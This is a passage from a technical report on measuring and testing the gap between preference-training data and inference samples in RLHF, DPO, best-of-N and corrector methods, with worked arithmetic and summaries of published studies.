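Density ratios treat a response missing from the data as completely unknown, even if the data contain a close paraphrase. Real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones. The generalized coverage coefficient in *Beyond RLHF* accounts for this, and the first inequality can too if we replace M with the largest factor by which the squared error of any model in the class grows from π_data to π_ref. If the reward model errs only on long responses, and long responses are twice as common at inference, that factor is 2, however extreme the density ratios for individual responses are. Generalization can also do harm, as when a reward model learns to reward one generator's style instead of quality.

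The constants in these guarantees are too loose to predict the loss in a particular run. In the case with C = 16 and ε = 0.1, the three terms in the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism add up to 1.2, which is above the maximum possible loss of 1, while the actual loss in the example was 0.14. The guarantee for χPO also includes the logarithm of the number of possible policies. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters and 64,000 pairs, that factor alone pushes the bound above 1,000 (author's own arithmetic). The χPO guarantee also contains e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, because once one response nearly always wins, the labels give little information about the size of the difference in reward.

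Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that squared error under π_ref may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be conservative. Average squared error also doesn't show where the reward model errs or in which direction. If the reward model in the running example had underrated the empty answers by one point instead of overrating them, its squared error would have been the same, but best-of-N would have improved with every increase in N.

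## Measuring the gap between labelled responses and inference samples

In the best-of-N example, the loss depended on how much more common empty answers were in the reference model's samples than in the preference data. For a real dataset, developers don't know this figure in advance, so they have to estimate it by sampling the model and comparing the samples with the labelled responses.

### Setting up the comparison

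1. Before any training, set aside a random part of the dataset's prompts. A model fine-tuned on the preferred responses may have memorized them, and a comparison on the same prompts would then understate the gap.
2. Sample several responses to each of these prompts with the exact settings of the deployed system, including numerical precision, system prompt, temperature, truncation and maximum length.
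3. Remove differences that come only from the file format, such as trailing spaces.
4. Compare the fresh samples with the preferred responses, with the rejected responses, and with both pooled.
5. Split the fresh samples at random into two halves and compare the halves in the same way. This shows what each measurement gives when there is no gap.

A comparison of labelled responses with inference samples has to use matched prompts, because answers to coding questions differ from answers to chat questions even when the same model wrote both. Matching the prompts means the comparison can't detect a shift in the prompts themselves. Detecting that shift requires comparing the dataset's prompts with the ones users send.

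For a reward model, the relevant comparison is between fresh samples and the pooled chosen and rejected responses. For a map that starts from rejected responses, it is between fresh samples and the rejected responses alone. Making both comparisons also helps to identify the cause of a gap. If π_ref wrote all the pairs and nobody filtered them, only the pooled responses match the fresh samples. In the one-dimensional case of preference flow matching, the best possible classifier would tell fresh from rejected responses with 62.5% accuracy, but fresh from pooled responses with only 50% (author's own arithmetic). If the pooled responses differ from the fresh samples too, the cause is another generator, different settings or a filter. It also helps to compare the spread of quality as well as the average, because pairs made from the best and worst of 16 samples can have the right average but include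 almost no responses of middling quality.

In the table, y and y′ are fresh samples, and z and z′ are labelled responses. The density ratio of the inference source P to the training distribution Q is ρ = P/Q.

| Measurement | Formula | Access needed | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log π_ref(z) in total, or divided by the number of tokens | Token probabilities of the reference model | Labelled responses that the reference model would seldom give |
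| Classifier odds | ρ(y) = c(y) / (1 − c(y)), where c(y) is the estimated probability that y is fresh and the two sets are equally large | Texts only | Any difference the classifier can learn, for each response |
| Kernel two-sample test | E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z), where k measures similarity | Texts only, with several per prompt | Whether the two sets differ as a whole |
| Embedding distance | Distance between the average embeddings of the two sets | Texts and an embedding model | Differences in topic and style |
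| Effective sample size | (Σρ)² / Σρ² over the labelled responses | Density ratios | How much reweighting the data would cost |

### Log-probabilities of the labelled responses

A response's total log-probability falls as it gets longer, so a fixed cut-off mostly separates short responses from long ones. *P²-DPO* (2026), an alignment method for models that answer prompts about images, counts a response as on-policy if its probability under π_ref exceeds a constant ε, which it describes only as small and positive. Most values of ε that accept short answers would reject the model's own long ones.

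Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this but can hide a single token that the model would almost never produce. If 499 tokens each have a negative log-probability of 0.4 nats and one has 20, a probability of about two in a billion, the average rises only from 0.40 to 0.44 (author's own arithmetic). It therefore helps to also record the least likely token in each response.

A labelled response can also be too likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measure consistency with a weight taken from an earlier method called WPO:

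w(x, y) = exp( average over tokens of log[ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] )

Here π(y_t) is the probability of the actual token given the text before it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is the average probability of a sampled token, so a response is not penalised for positions where the model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report that the weight is usually above 0.9 for on-policy data and below 0.6 for off-policy data.

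If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, fresh samples have a typical weight of 0.88, while a response that always takes the likelier option has a weight of 1.10 (author's own arithmetic). Text that another model wrote with greedy decoding could therefore look more on-policy than the model's own samples. It is safest to compare the weights of labelled responses with those of fresh samples and to treat a difference in either direction as a sign of a gap.

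All these figures concern how likely the labelled responses are under π_ref. A method that scores fresh samples needs the opposite, which is how likely the fresh samples are under π_data. Someone who has the generators' weights can compute this directly. For the OLMo data, where half of the responses came from each of two models, it is

log ρ(y) = log π_ref(y | x) − log(½ π_32B(y | x) + ½ π_7B(y | x))

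and its average over fresh samples estimates KL(π_ref ‖ π_data). Without the generators' weights, as with UltraFeedback, a developer has to work from the texts.

### A classifier and the ratio in its odds

The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell fresh samples from labelled responses. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that gives a response an 80% probability of being fresh implies a density ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With unequal numbers, the ratio is the odds times the number of labelled responses, divided by the number of fresh samples.

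*Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) shows why the prompts must match. Its states and actions correspond to prompts and responses here. The odds for a state and an action together are the ratio for the action given the state, multiplied by the ratio for the state. The state ratio is constant if the labelled responses and inference samples use the same prompts in the same proportions. Otherwise, dividing it out requires another classifier trained on prompts alone.

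Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers, because a classifier can label every example correctly and still estimate the odds badly. *Balanced off-policy evaluation in general action spaces* (2019) uses earlier results to show that minimizing the classifier's risk also minimizes the error in the density ratio. Classifiers trained with logistic loss should therefore be compared by their loss on held-out data. As a further check, the estimated ratios should average about 1 over held-out labelled responses.

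If a classifier has accuracy a on balanced held-out data, the total variation between labelled responses and inference samples is at least 2a − 1. Chen and colleagues call one minus the total variation the overlap coefficient. It is at most 0.75 when accuracy is 62.5%, and at most 0.02 when accuracy is 99% (this report's calculation).

The classifier can't measure very large ratios. Suppose a kind of response makes up 10% of the fresh samples and is 10,000 times rarer in the labelled data. A set of 5,000 labelled responses would contain no example of it 95% of the time (author's own arithmetic), so the classifier couldn't distinguish this ratio from an infinite one. Chen and colleagues warn that a fitted ratio in such regions is an extrapolation.

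One way to avoid unstable values is to compare with a mixture. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) train models with the ratio of the preferred distribution to a mixture of preferred and rejected ones. If the preferred share of the mixture is α, this ratio cannot exceed 1/α. The same idea works for measurement, where the ratio of P to an even mixture of P and Q is 2c(y), which never exceeds 2. But ordinary ratios of 100 and 10,000 become 1.98 and 1.9998 (author's own arithmetic), so the mixture ratio cannot show how thin the overlap is.

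### The 0.2 split for images, and what text needs

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, used classifier odds to study when pre-training makes image models more robust. They divided three datasets into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and images that could not:

1. They combined each dataset with 100,000 ImageNet images and fine-tuned a large pre-trained image model to tell the two apart.
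2. They split the dataset into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine.
3. They multiplied the classifier's raw outputs by a constant fitted on separate data, because large networks tend to be overconfident, and checked that the predicted probabilities matched the actual shares.
4. They put an image in the out-of-support part if its density under ImageNet was less than 0.2 times its density under the new dataset.

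ImageNet is the training distribution here, so the cut lies at ρ = 5 in this report's notation.

| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (closely resembles ImageNet) | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch (sketches) | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 |

On the sketches and artworks, pre-training improved robustness much more in the out-of-support part than in the in-support part, so the split captured a real difference in how models fail. The results on ImageNet-V2 give reason for caution, though. The method placed 81% of that dataset out of support, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.65 from ImageNet (author's own arithmetic). Yet Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the two parts hard to tell apart by eye, and pre-training helped little on either. They suggest that the lower accuracy on this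 dataset may come from harder examples.

They do not derive the value 0.2, and "out of support" is an imprecise name for the samples it marks. In the one-dimensional flow-matching case, ρ exceeds 5 for every response with a win rate above 0.9, so the rule would label the best tenth of fresh samples out of support even though support inclusion holds (author's own arithmetic).

Applying the method to text requires several changes. The classifier needs a text encoder and matched prompts, and all responses to one prompt must go into the same fold, or the classifier can recognize a held-out response by its subject. It should score fresh samples, since the learned component will receive those. Longer responses give the classifier more evidence, so a fixed cut-off will mark more long responses than short ones. It is better to report the share of fresh samples beyond several cut-offs, such as 2,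 5 and 20, separately for short and long responses.

### Kernel tests and embeddings

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether a commercial service runs the language model it advertises. The test compares two sets of responses using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose formula is in the table. If both sets come from one distribution, two responses from different sets are on average as similar as two from the same set, and the MMD is zero. To check whether an estimated MMD is larger than chance would produce, one shuffles responses between the sets many times and recomputes the estimate each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an estimate at least as large as the original.

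How well a test detects a gap depends heavily on its similarity measure. Counting only exact matches can in theory detect any difference, but small samples of long text contain no exact matches. Gao and colleagues had more success counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. With an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts and at most 50 tokens per sample, this test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against versions of a model with compressed weights or a hidden watermark. It was much weaker against half-precision weights. When they compared different models character by character, the test detected every substitution except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

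*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had less success with the same test. For compressed versions of smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the test's allowed false-positive rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. Fresh samples should therefore be generated with the same software as the deployed system.

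A preference dataset usually contains only one preferred response per prompt, so E k(z, z′) has no pairs to average over when the prompts must match, a problem these audits did not have. A simple alternative is to add the preferred response to ten fresh samples from the reference model and rank all eleven by their average similarity to the others. If there were no gap, and ignoring ties, the preferred response would rank last for one prompt in eleven, or about 9% (author's own arithmetic), so a much higher rate shows a gap.

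With enough data, any of these tests will detect a trivial difference, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean the gap is large. The MMD itself is more informative when you have another value to compare it with. Gao and colleagues found that one provider's version of Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original weights, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Embedding distances also need a baseline. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) used BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, to score the similarity of responses to the same prompt. The average score was 0.482 for two responses from one model and 0.220 for responses from different models. The second figure would mean little without the first, which shows how much one model's responses vary. Embeddings can miss differences that matter, since two solutions that differ only in the final number may have nearly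 the same embedding. Comparing only the average embeddings of the labelled responses and the inference samples also misses any difference in spread.

### What the data are worth after reweighting

Suppose that 90% of the preference pairs have a density ratio of 0.5 and the other 10% have a ratio of 5.5. (All figures in this subsection are the author's own arithmetic.) The mean is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1, as it should be. The second moment is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 30.25 = 3.25. When the mean is 1, the effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by the second moment, so 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 3,080.

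The high-ratio pairs make up a tenth of the data but represent 55% of what the inference source produces. The 0.2 rule would classify that 55% as out of support, even though the dataset contains 1,000 such pairs. Losing two-thirds of the sample is inconvenient but may be tolerable with 10,000 pairs.

These ratios are for whole pairs. If they were for single responses, and the two responses in each pair were drawn independently, the ratio for a pair would be the product of its two responses' ratios. The second moment would then be 3.25², or about 10.6, and the 10,000 pairs would have an effective sample size of about 950.

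The estimate can also be far too high. If another kind of pair makes up 1% of what the inference source produces but only one in 100,000 of the data, its ratio is 1,000, and including it lowers the true effective sample size from 3,080 to about 760. But a dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain no such pair 90% of the time, and the formula would then still give roughly 3,080. A low estimate is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a high estimate is that there is none.

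The effective sample size also depends on which ratios go into the formula. Exact ratios for whole texts usually give a value close to zero, while ratios from a classifier are smoother and give a higher one.

### Why a perfect classifier may mean little

If every labelled response opens with "Certainly!" and no fresh sample does, a classifier will separate the two sets perfectly. Their overlap is then zero, even though deleting that word from the labelled responses might make the sets identical.

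Responses from real models are almost as easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five commercial chat models, and it identified which model wrote a response with 97.1% accuracy. Another classifier distinguished responses from Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training with 96.8% accuracy. Near-perfect separation is therefore normal whenever another model wrote the data, and it does little to predict whether a reward model will fail.

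Removing the obvious cues does not solve this. Among four open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each response, and it stayed above 90% after another model paraphrased the text.

A classifier is more useful when it is given only features that bear on quality, such as correctness, length, refusals and tool calls, so that it measures the gap in those features alone. But stylistic differences that look superficial can also matter. If "Certainly!" appeared mostly in preferred responses, for example, the reward model may have learned to reward it, and only testing its scores on fresh samples would show whether it had.

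### How a real gap can go unnoticed

Low classifier accuracy is even harder to interpret than high accuracy, because distributions that barely overlap can still produce it. Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish responses that one model gave under different decoding settings. Its highest accuracy was 59.6%, for greedy decoding against ordinary sampling. Yet for any one prompt these two distributions barely overlap, since greedy decoding always returns the same response and sampling seldom returns it. The classifier did not detect this because it judged single responses to prompts it had not seen in training. Token probabilities would reveal the difference, as would sampling the same prompt twice.

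Weak classifiers also miss other kinds of differences. On four models without instruction training, accuracy ranged from 66.0% to 87.3% depending on which language model Sun and colleagues used as the classifier.

The more serious danger is a rare kind of response that is missing from both samples. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains a convincing but dangerous medical claim, and that none of the labelled responses does. A set of 5,000 fresh samples would have a 61% chance of containing no such response, and every measurement in the table would then miss the problem. A system that answers 10,000 requests a day with best-of-64 would generate about 64 of these responses daily. Writing prompts likely to elicit them, and reading the highest-scoring responses from large batches, is a more efficient way to find them than drawing more ordinary samples.

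### When to measure again

Any change to the model's weights calls for a new measurement, even if the change seems unrelated to the task. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia articles. Their test detected the change more than half of the time after just one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

The same applies to a new system prompt or prompt template, a different temperature or truncation rule, a longer maximum length, and access to new tools. After a change in decoding, token probabilities and repeated samples are more informative than a text classifier. A larger N in best-of-N makes rarer responses matter, so it requires a larger set of fresh samples, even though the distribution of each sample stays the same.

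A model behind a commercial interface can change without notice. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 did not match the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a developer can afford to repeat the test every week against a stored set of samples.

### No accepted threshold

There is no accepted threshold for when a gap in alignment data is too large. Chen and colleagues note that the fields they survey have no common standard even for reporting such diagnostics. The values of 0.9 and 0.6 in *InCo-DPO* are what its developers usually observed, and nobody has shown that training fails below either. The 0.2 rule comes from work on images, where researchers used it to divide datasets for an experiment.

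A universal threshold may not be possible, because the size of a gap predicts harm only loosely. Gao and colleagues found that, across pairs of services and model versions, the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy on programming problems. Wang and colleagues found that a lightly tuned Mistral model did better when trained on responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B than on its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B did worse when trained on off-policy responses than on their own.

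## Testing whether the learned preference signal works on inference samples

The direct way to test whether the distribution shift does harm is to label some inference samples and check whether the learned component makes more or worse mistakes on them than on the original preference data.

### A test on fresh pairs

1. Take prompts that played no part in training, and sample two responses to each from the inference source, with the deployed settings.
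2. Mix these fresh pairs with pairs from the held-out split of the original data.
3. Have the same judges choose the better response in every pair, without telling them which set it belongs to.
4. On each set, count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the judges preferred.

The new judges relabel the old pairs because their standards may differ from the original annotators', and that difference alone could lower the measured accuracy. The same test can be applied to a DPO model using its implicit reward. For a network that rewrites responses, judges compare each rewrite with the original response.

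Accuracy can also fall because the fresh pairs are harder. Two samples from one model are often about equally good, while a dataset built from many models contains pairs of very unequal quality. If the typical difference in true score shrinks from two points to one, even a reward model that assigns the true scores will agree with the judges 73% of the time instead of 88%.

Labelling some pairs twice shows how large a drop in accuracy to expect. If two interchangeable judges agree on a share a of the pairs, no reward model can match a single judge on more than (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 of them. That limit is 88% when the judges agree on 79% of pairs, and 73% when they agree on 61% (author's own arithmetic).

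The other check is whether the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its average confidence equals its accuracy. Its confidence on a pair is the Bradley-Terry probability it gives to the higher-scored response. If accuracy falls to 73% and average confidence falls with it, its scores reflect that the pairs are close, but if average confidence stays at 88%, its score differences are too large. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them.

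The effect of poor calibration depends on the method. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all doesn't change which sample it selects. In reinforcement learning, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, which lets the policy move further from π_ref than the developer intended.

### How many labels the test needs

The figures below are the author's own arithmetic. They use 95% confidence and, for comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

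| Question | Pairs to label |
|---|---|
| What is the accuracy, if it is near 75%, to within about 4 points either way? | 400 |
| Has accuracy fallen from 75% to 70%? | About 1,250 in each set |
| The same, if a very large labelled set has already fixed the 75% | About 610 fresh pairs |
| Is one reward model 5 points better than another on the same fresh pairs, if exactly one of them is right on 15% of pairs? | About 470 |

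These numbers assume one pair per prompt. Collecting five pairs from each prompt is easier, but a reward model that misjudges one pair will often misjudge the others. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same prompt, 400 such pairs carry as much information as about 220 independent ones. Labeling errors also increase the number of pairs needed. If judges choose the wrong response in 20% of pairs at random, a fall in true accuracy from 75% to 70% appears as a fall from 65% to 62%. Detecting it takes about 4,040 pairs in each set, more than three times as many as with error-free labels (author's own arithmetic for both calculations).

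A language model can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but the fresh responses may be unfamiliar to it too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the stronger model was less accurate than the weak classifier. They also found that weak models differing only in their random seed varied much more in accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data.

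A developer who uses a language model as judge should first compare its choices with a few hundred human choices on pairs of inference samples, since agreement on the preference data is weak evidence of agreement on the new pairs.

### Why best-of-N needs a test of its own

Random pairs seldom contain the responses that best-of-N selects. In the earlier example, 6.25% of the reference model's answers were good, and 1% were fluent but empty. The reward model scored the empty answers slightly above the good ones, but it is still right on 98.9% of random pairs of one good and one worthless answer. A test with 400 random pairs has a 61% chance of containing no pair of a good and an empty answer. Yet best-of-256 with this reward model returns a good answer only 8% of the time.

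Comparing the two highest-scored answers from each batch of 64 shows the problem clearly. In about a third of batches, the top answer is empty and the runner-up is good. When the two differ in quality, the reward model ranks them correctly only about 9% of the time (author's arithmetic for this example).

Low accuracy among the top answers can also be harmless. If the five best-scored answers are all excellent, judges will find it hard to rank them and so will the reward model, but any of the five would do. What matters in the end is the quality of the answer that best-of-N returns, and a plot of quality against N shows this:

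1. Draw 256 responses to each of several hundred held-out prompts, keep them in random order, and score them.
2. For N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, find the highest-scored response among the first N.
3. Have a judge rate each selected response without seeing its score or N.
4. Plot the average rating and the average reward score against N, with N on a logarithmic axis.

The nine values of N require about five ratings per prompt instead of nine, because each doubling of N has only a 50% chance of producing a new winner (author's own arithmetic). The plot has to extend at least to the N in use, because best-of-N theory allows quality to fall at any N beyond the plotted range.

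The judge must be independent of the reward model, because a judge trained on the same preference data may share its mistakes, and the two curves would then rise together while the answers got worse. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answers avoids this problem. If the reward score keeps rising after the rating has started to fall, N is too large. With 400 prompts and a pass-or-fail rating, each point on the plot is accurate to about five percentage points (author's arithmetic). That is enough to detect the fall from 64% to 52% between N = 32 and N = 64 in the example.

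### What a benchmark score predicts

Most developers use a public benchmark instead of labelling fresh pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *REWARDBENCH 2*, and tested how well its scores predict results in use. Each of its 1,865 prompts comes with several answers. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A pool of 20 models wrote most of the answers.

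In Malik and colleagues' best-of-N test, a single model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in that quality between reward models (0.87² ≈ 0.76).

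This suggests that anyone choosing a reward model can treat its accuracy on other models' answers as a fair guide to its accuracy on their own model's answers. But the correlation is limited evidence about distribution shift. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which raises any correlation. The correlation also wouldn't change if all the reward models lost the same amount of accuracy, such as ten points, between the benchmark and Tulu's responses. And with only 16 samples, a kind of overrated answer that occurs once in a thousand would appear in under 2% of batches (author's own arithmetic).

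Results were different in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version aligned with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level, so a higher benchmark score did not improve the policy within that range.

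Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu series. Malik and colleagues call this a mismatch of lineage, though both lineages descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. All 17 reward models also used the policy's tokenizer, so Malik and colleagues did not test unrelated model families. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the performance gap.

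The benchmark still predicted how well reward models chose among the starting policy's responses, so the trouble probably arises as PPO moves the policy away from those responses. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This could make a Tulu policy's answers more like Llama's without making them better, though nobody has tested that explanation. In either case, a reward model that passes a test on the starting policy may still fail later. Developers who use reinforcement learning should therefore repeat the fresh-pair test on samples from intermediate versions of the policy, particularly if they don't follow Ackermann and colleagues' proposal to retrain the reward model during training.

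### Accuracy across preference datasets

DPO's implicit reward seems to transfer to other datasets less well than a separately trained, or explicit, reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on three preference datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested each on its own dataset and on five others. The two kinds were about equally accurate on their own datasets, averaging 76.7% for implicit rewards and 76.6% for explicit ones. On the other datasets, implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and explicit ones 66.3% (averages calculated for this report).

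The choice between implicit and explicit rewards therefore matters much less than the change of dataset, which lowered accuracy by more than ten points with either type. Part of that drop could be because some test sets are harder. Comparing different reward models on the same test set avoids this problem. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B.

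| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 58.0 | 74.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2 | 54.2 | 74.1 |

Training on UltraFeedback worked as well for Chatbot Arena as training on Chatbot Arena itself, but training on Chatbot Arena lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by more than 11 points. One reason may be that UltraFeedback was about 15 times larger. Both transferred poorly to HH-RLHF, where the Chatbot Arena model was barely more accurate than guessing. How well a preference dataset transfers can therefore depend heavily on the source of the inference samples.

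Lin and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment that comes close to the fresh-pair test. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them using UltraFeedback's procedure. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the explicit one. It also led to a weaker aligned model. After two further rounds of DPO on fresh responses, a Gemma-2B model reached a win rate against GPT-4 of 11.1% when the implicit reward labelled those responses, and 13.9% when an explicit reward model did.

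These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the three-point difference is not an estimate for models in use now. It also didn't hold in every case. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit reward model on two of the five other datasets.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used newer models to measure how much reward models' performance drops when the dataset changes. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones about 8 billion, from the Llama and Qwen families. Three datasets covered helpfulness and three covered harmlessness, and the paper tested each reward model on the other two datasets in its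 group.

On an unfamiliar dataset, the large model was on average 6.4 points less accurate than one trained on that dataset's own correct labels. Models trained on correct labels from a different dataset were 5.2 points behind, and the small model's labelling errors accounted for the other 1.2. More careful labelling of the original responses could therefore have removed less than a fifth of the loss.

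The losses varied widely. A large Llama model with correct labels scored 72.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness data after training on that dataset, 64.7% after training on UltraFeedback, and 61.0% after training on HelpSteer3, which is less than a sixth of the size. Larger models did not always score higher. After training on HelpSteer3 with correct labels, Qwen's 8B model scored 58.4% on Anthropic's data, while the 1.7B model scored 59.4%.

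The paper's remedy penalizes the large model for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. The penalty reduced the part of the gap caused by labelling errors from 1.2 points to 0.2. It also made best-of-4 selection on UltraFeedback 2.2 points more accurate than with plain weak-to-strong training, but most of the loss from changing datasets remained.

### Correctors attached to unfamiliar models

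A corrector is a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and writes a better answer. Developers can attach it to any model, including one available only through a commercial interface, so at inference it may correct answers from a model that contributed nothing to its training data. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such correctors in *Aligner* and attached them to 11 models.

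One advantage of the corrector over preference flow matching is that it could learn to leave good answers unchanged. Its training data paired ordinary answers from several models with improved versions, and when an answer was already good enough, the improved version was a copy. Preference flow matching uses only rejected responses as training inputs, so it has no such examples to learn from.

Ji and colleagues report one average over all 11 models, but only five of these test transfer, because the training data contained no answers from them. These five are GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat. The other six are Alpaca-7B, three Vicuna models and two smaller Llama 2 chat models. For the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the table shows each group's average improvement over the uncorrected answers, in percent (averages calculated for this report).

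| Test | Six models in the training data | Five models absent from it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in dialogue | 95 | 67 |
| Summarizing dialogue | 72 | 35 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 32 | 23 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 26 | 16 |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 13 | 19 |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 34 | 17 |
| TruthfulQA, reliability | 4 | 4 |

The corrector clearly helps models it never trained on, though on five of the seven measures it helps them less than the models it trained on. We can't attribute the whole difference to distribution shift, because the models absent from training include GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose answers left less to correct. On summaries, the improvement was 6% for GPT-4 and 84% for Beaver-7B, neither of which was in training.

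GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat are also doubtful cases, since both helped to write the improved answers. Only GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B were entirely new to the corrector, and none of them got worse on any measure. Claude 2 gained 58% and 69% on the two helpfulness tests, more than almost any other model. Llama2-70B-Chat became 7% less helpful on HarmfulQA, but Llama2-7B-Chat, whose answers were in the training data, also became 6% less helpful.

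The abstract of *Aligner* gives an average improvement in helpfulness of 68.9%, but its results section gives 21.9% for the same corrector. The 68.9% is the average of the first two rows of the table over all 11 models, and the 21.9% is the average of the two rows labelled helpfulness.

The later *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as soon as the upstream model has written it, and the model then continues from the corrected text. Its 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-chat's helpfulness by up to 41.2%, but this doesn't test transfer to unseen models, because the training data included answers from every model tested. The method also creates a new gap between training and inference. At inference, both models continue from sentences the small corrector wrote, whereas much stronger models, including GPT-4, wrote the corrections in the training data. Helpfulness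 rose over the early rounds of correction and later declined, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too long. Plotting quality against the number of rounds is therefore as useful here as plotting it against N.

A cleaner test of transfer would be to train two correctors on equal amounts of data, one with answers from the target model and one without, and attach each to that model. The target model's quality would then be the same in both cases.

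### Separating responses, prompts and annotation

Few of these comparisons change only one thing. In the table, "yes" means that the factor differs between training and testing.

| Comparison | Responses | Prompts | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, across datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, new responses from Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues, from Reddit posts to news articles | Yes | Yes | No |
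| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO with a reward model trained on other data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lin and colleagues present the move from Reddit posts to news articles as a shift in prompts. The same people labelled both, but the responses changed too, because summaries of news articles differ from summaries of Reddit posts. Changing the prompts unavoidably changes the responses.

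Malik and colleagues likewise blame mismatched prompts when a reward model trained only on the Skywork dataset did badly in PPO on Tulu's prompts. But Skywork has its own responses and labels as well as its own prompts, and any of the three could be responsible. Their separate result on lineage, meaning the model from which a reward model was trained, shows that two reward models can fail to different degrees under the same shift.

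Adding one more set of pairs to the fresh-pair test can separate the effects of annotation, responses, and prompts. The new judges label the original pairs, fresh responses to the original prompts, and fresh responses to real users' prompts. Comparing the reward model's accuracy on the original pairs under the old and new labels shows the effect of annotation. Under the new labels, comparing accuracy on the original pairs with accuracy on fresh responses to the same prompts shows the effect of the responses. Comparing fresh responses to the original prompts with fresh responses to users' prompts shows the effect of the prompts. Detecting a five-point drop in either of the last two comparisons takes about 1,250 pairs per set, or 3,750 labels in all (author's own arithmetic).

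## Collecting new responses from the reference model, and when that helps

If a learned preference signal works on the old pairs but fails on inference samples, the most direct repair is to train on pairs of inference samples. For methods that change the model, this becomes a loop:

1. Sample at least two responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have people or a judge model choose the better one.
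3. Train on the new pairs.
4. Repeat with the trained model until independent ratings stop improving.

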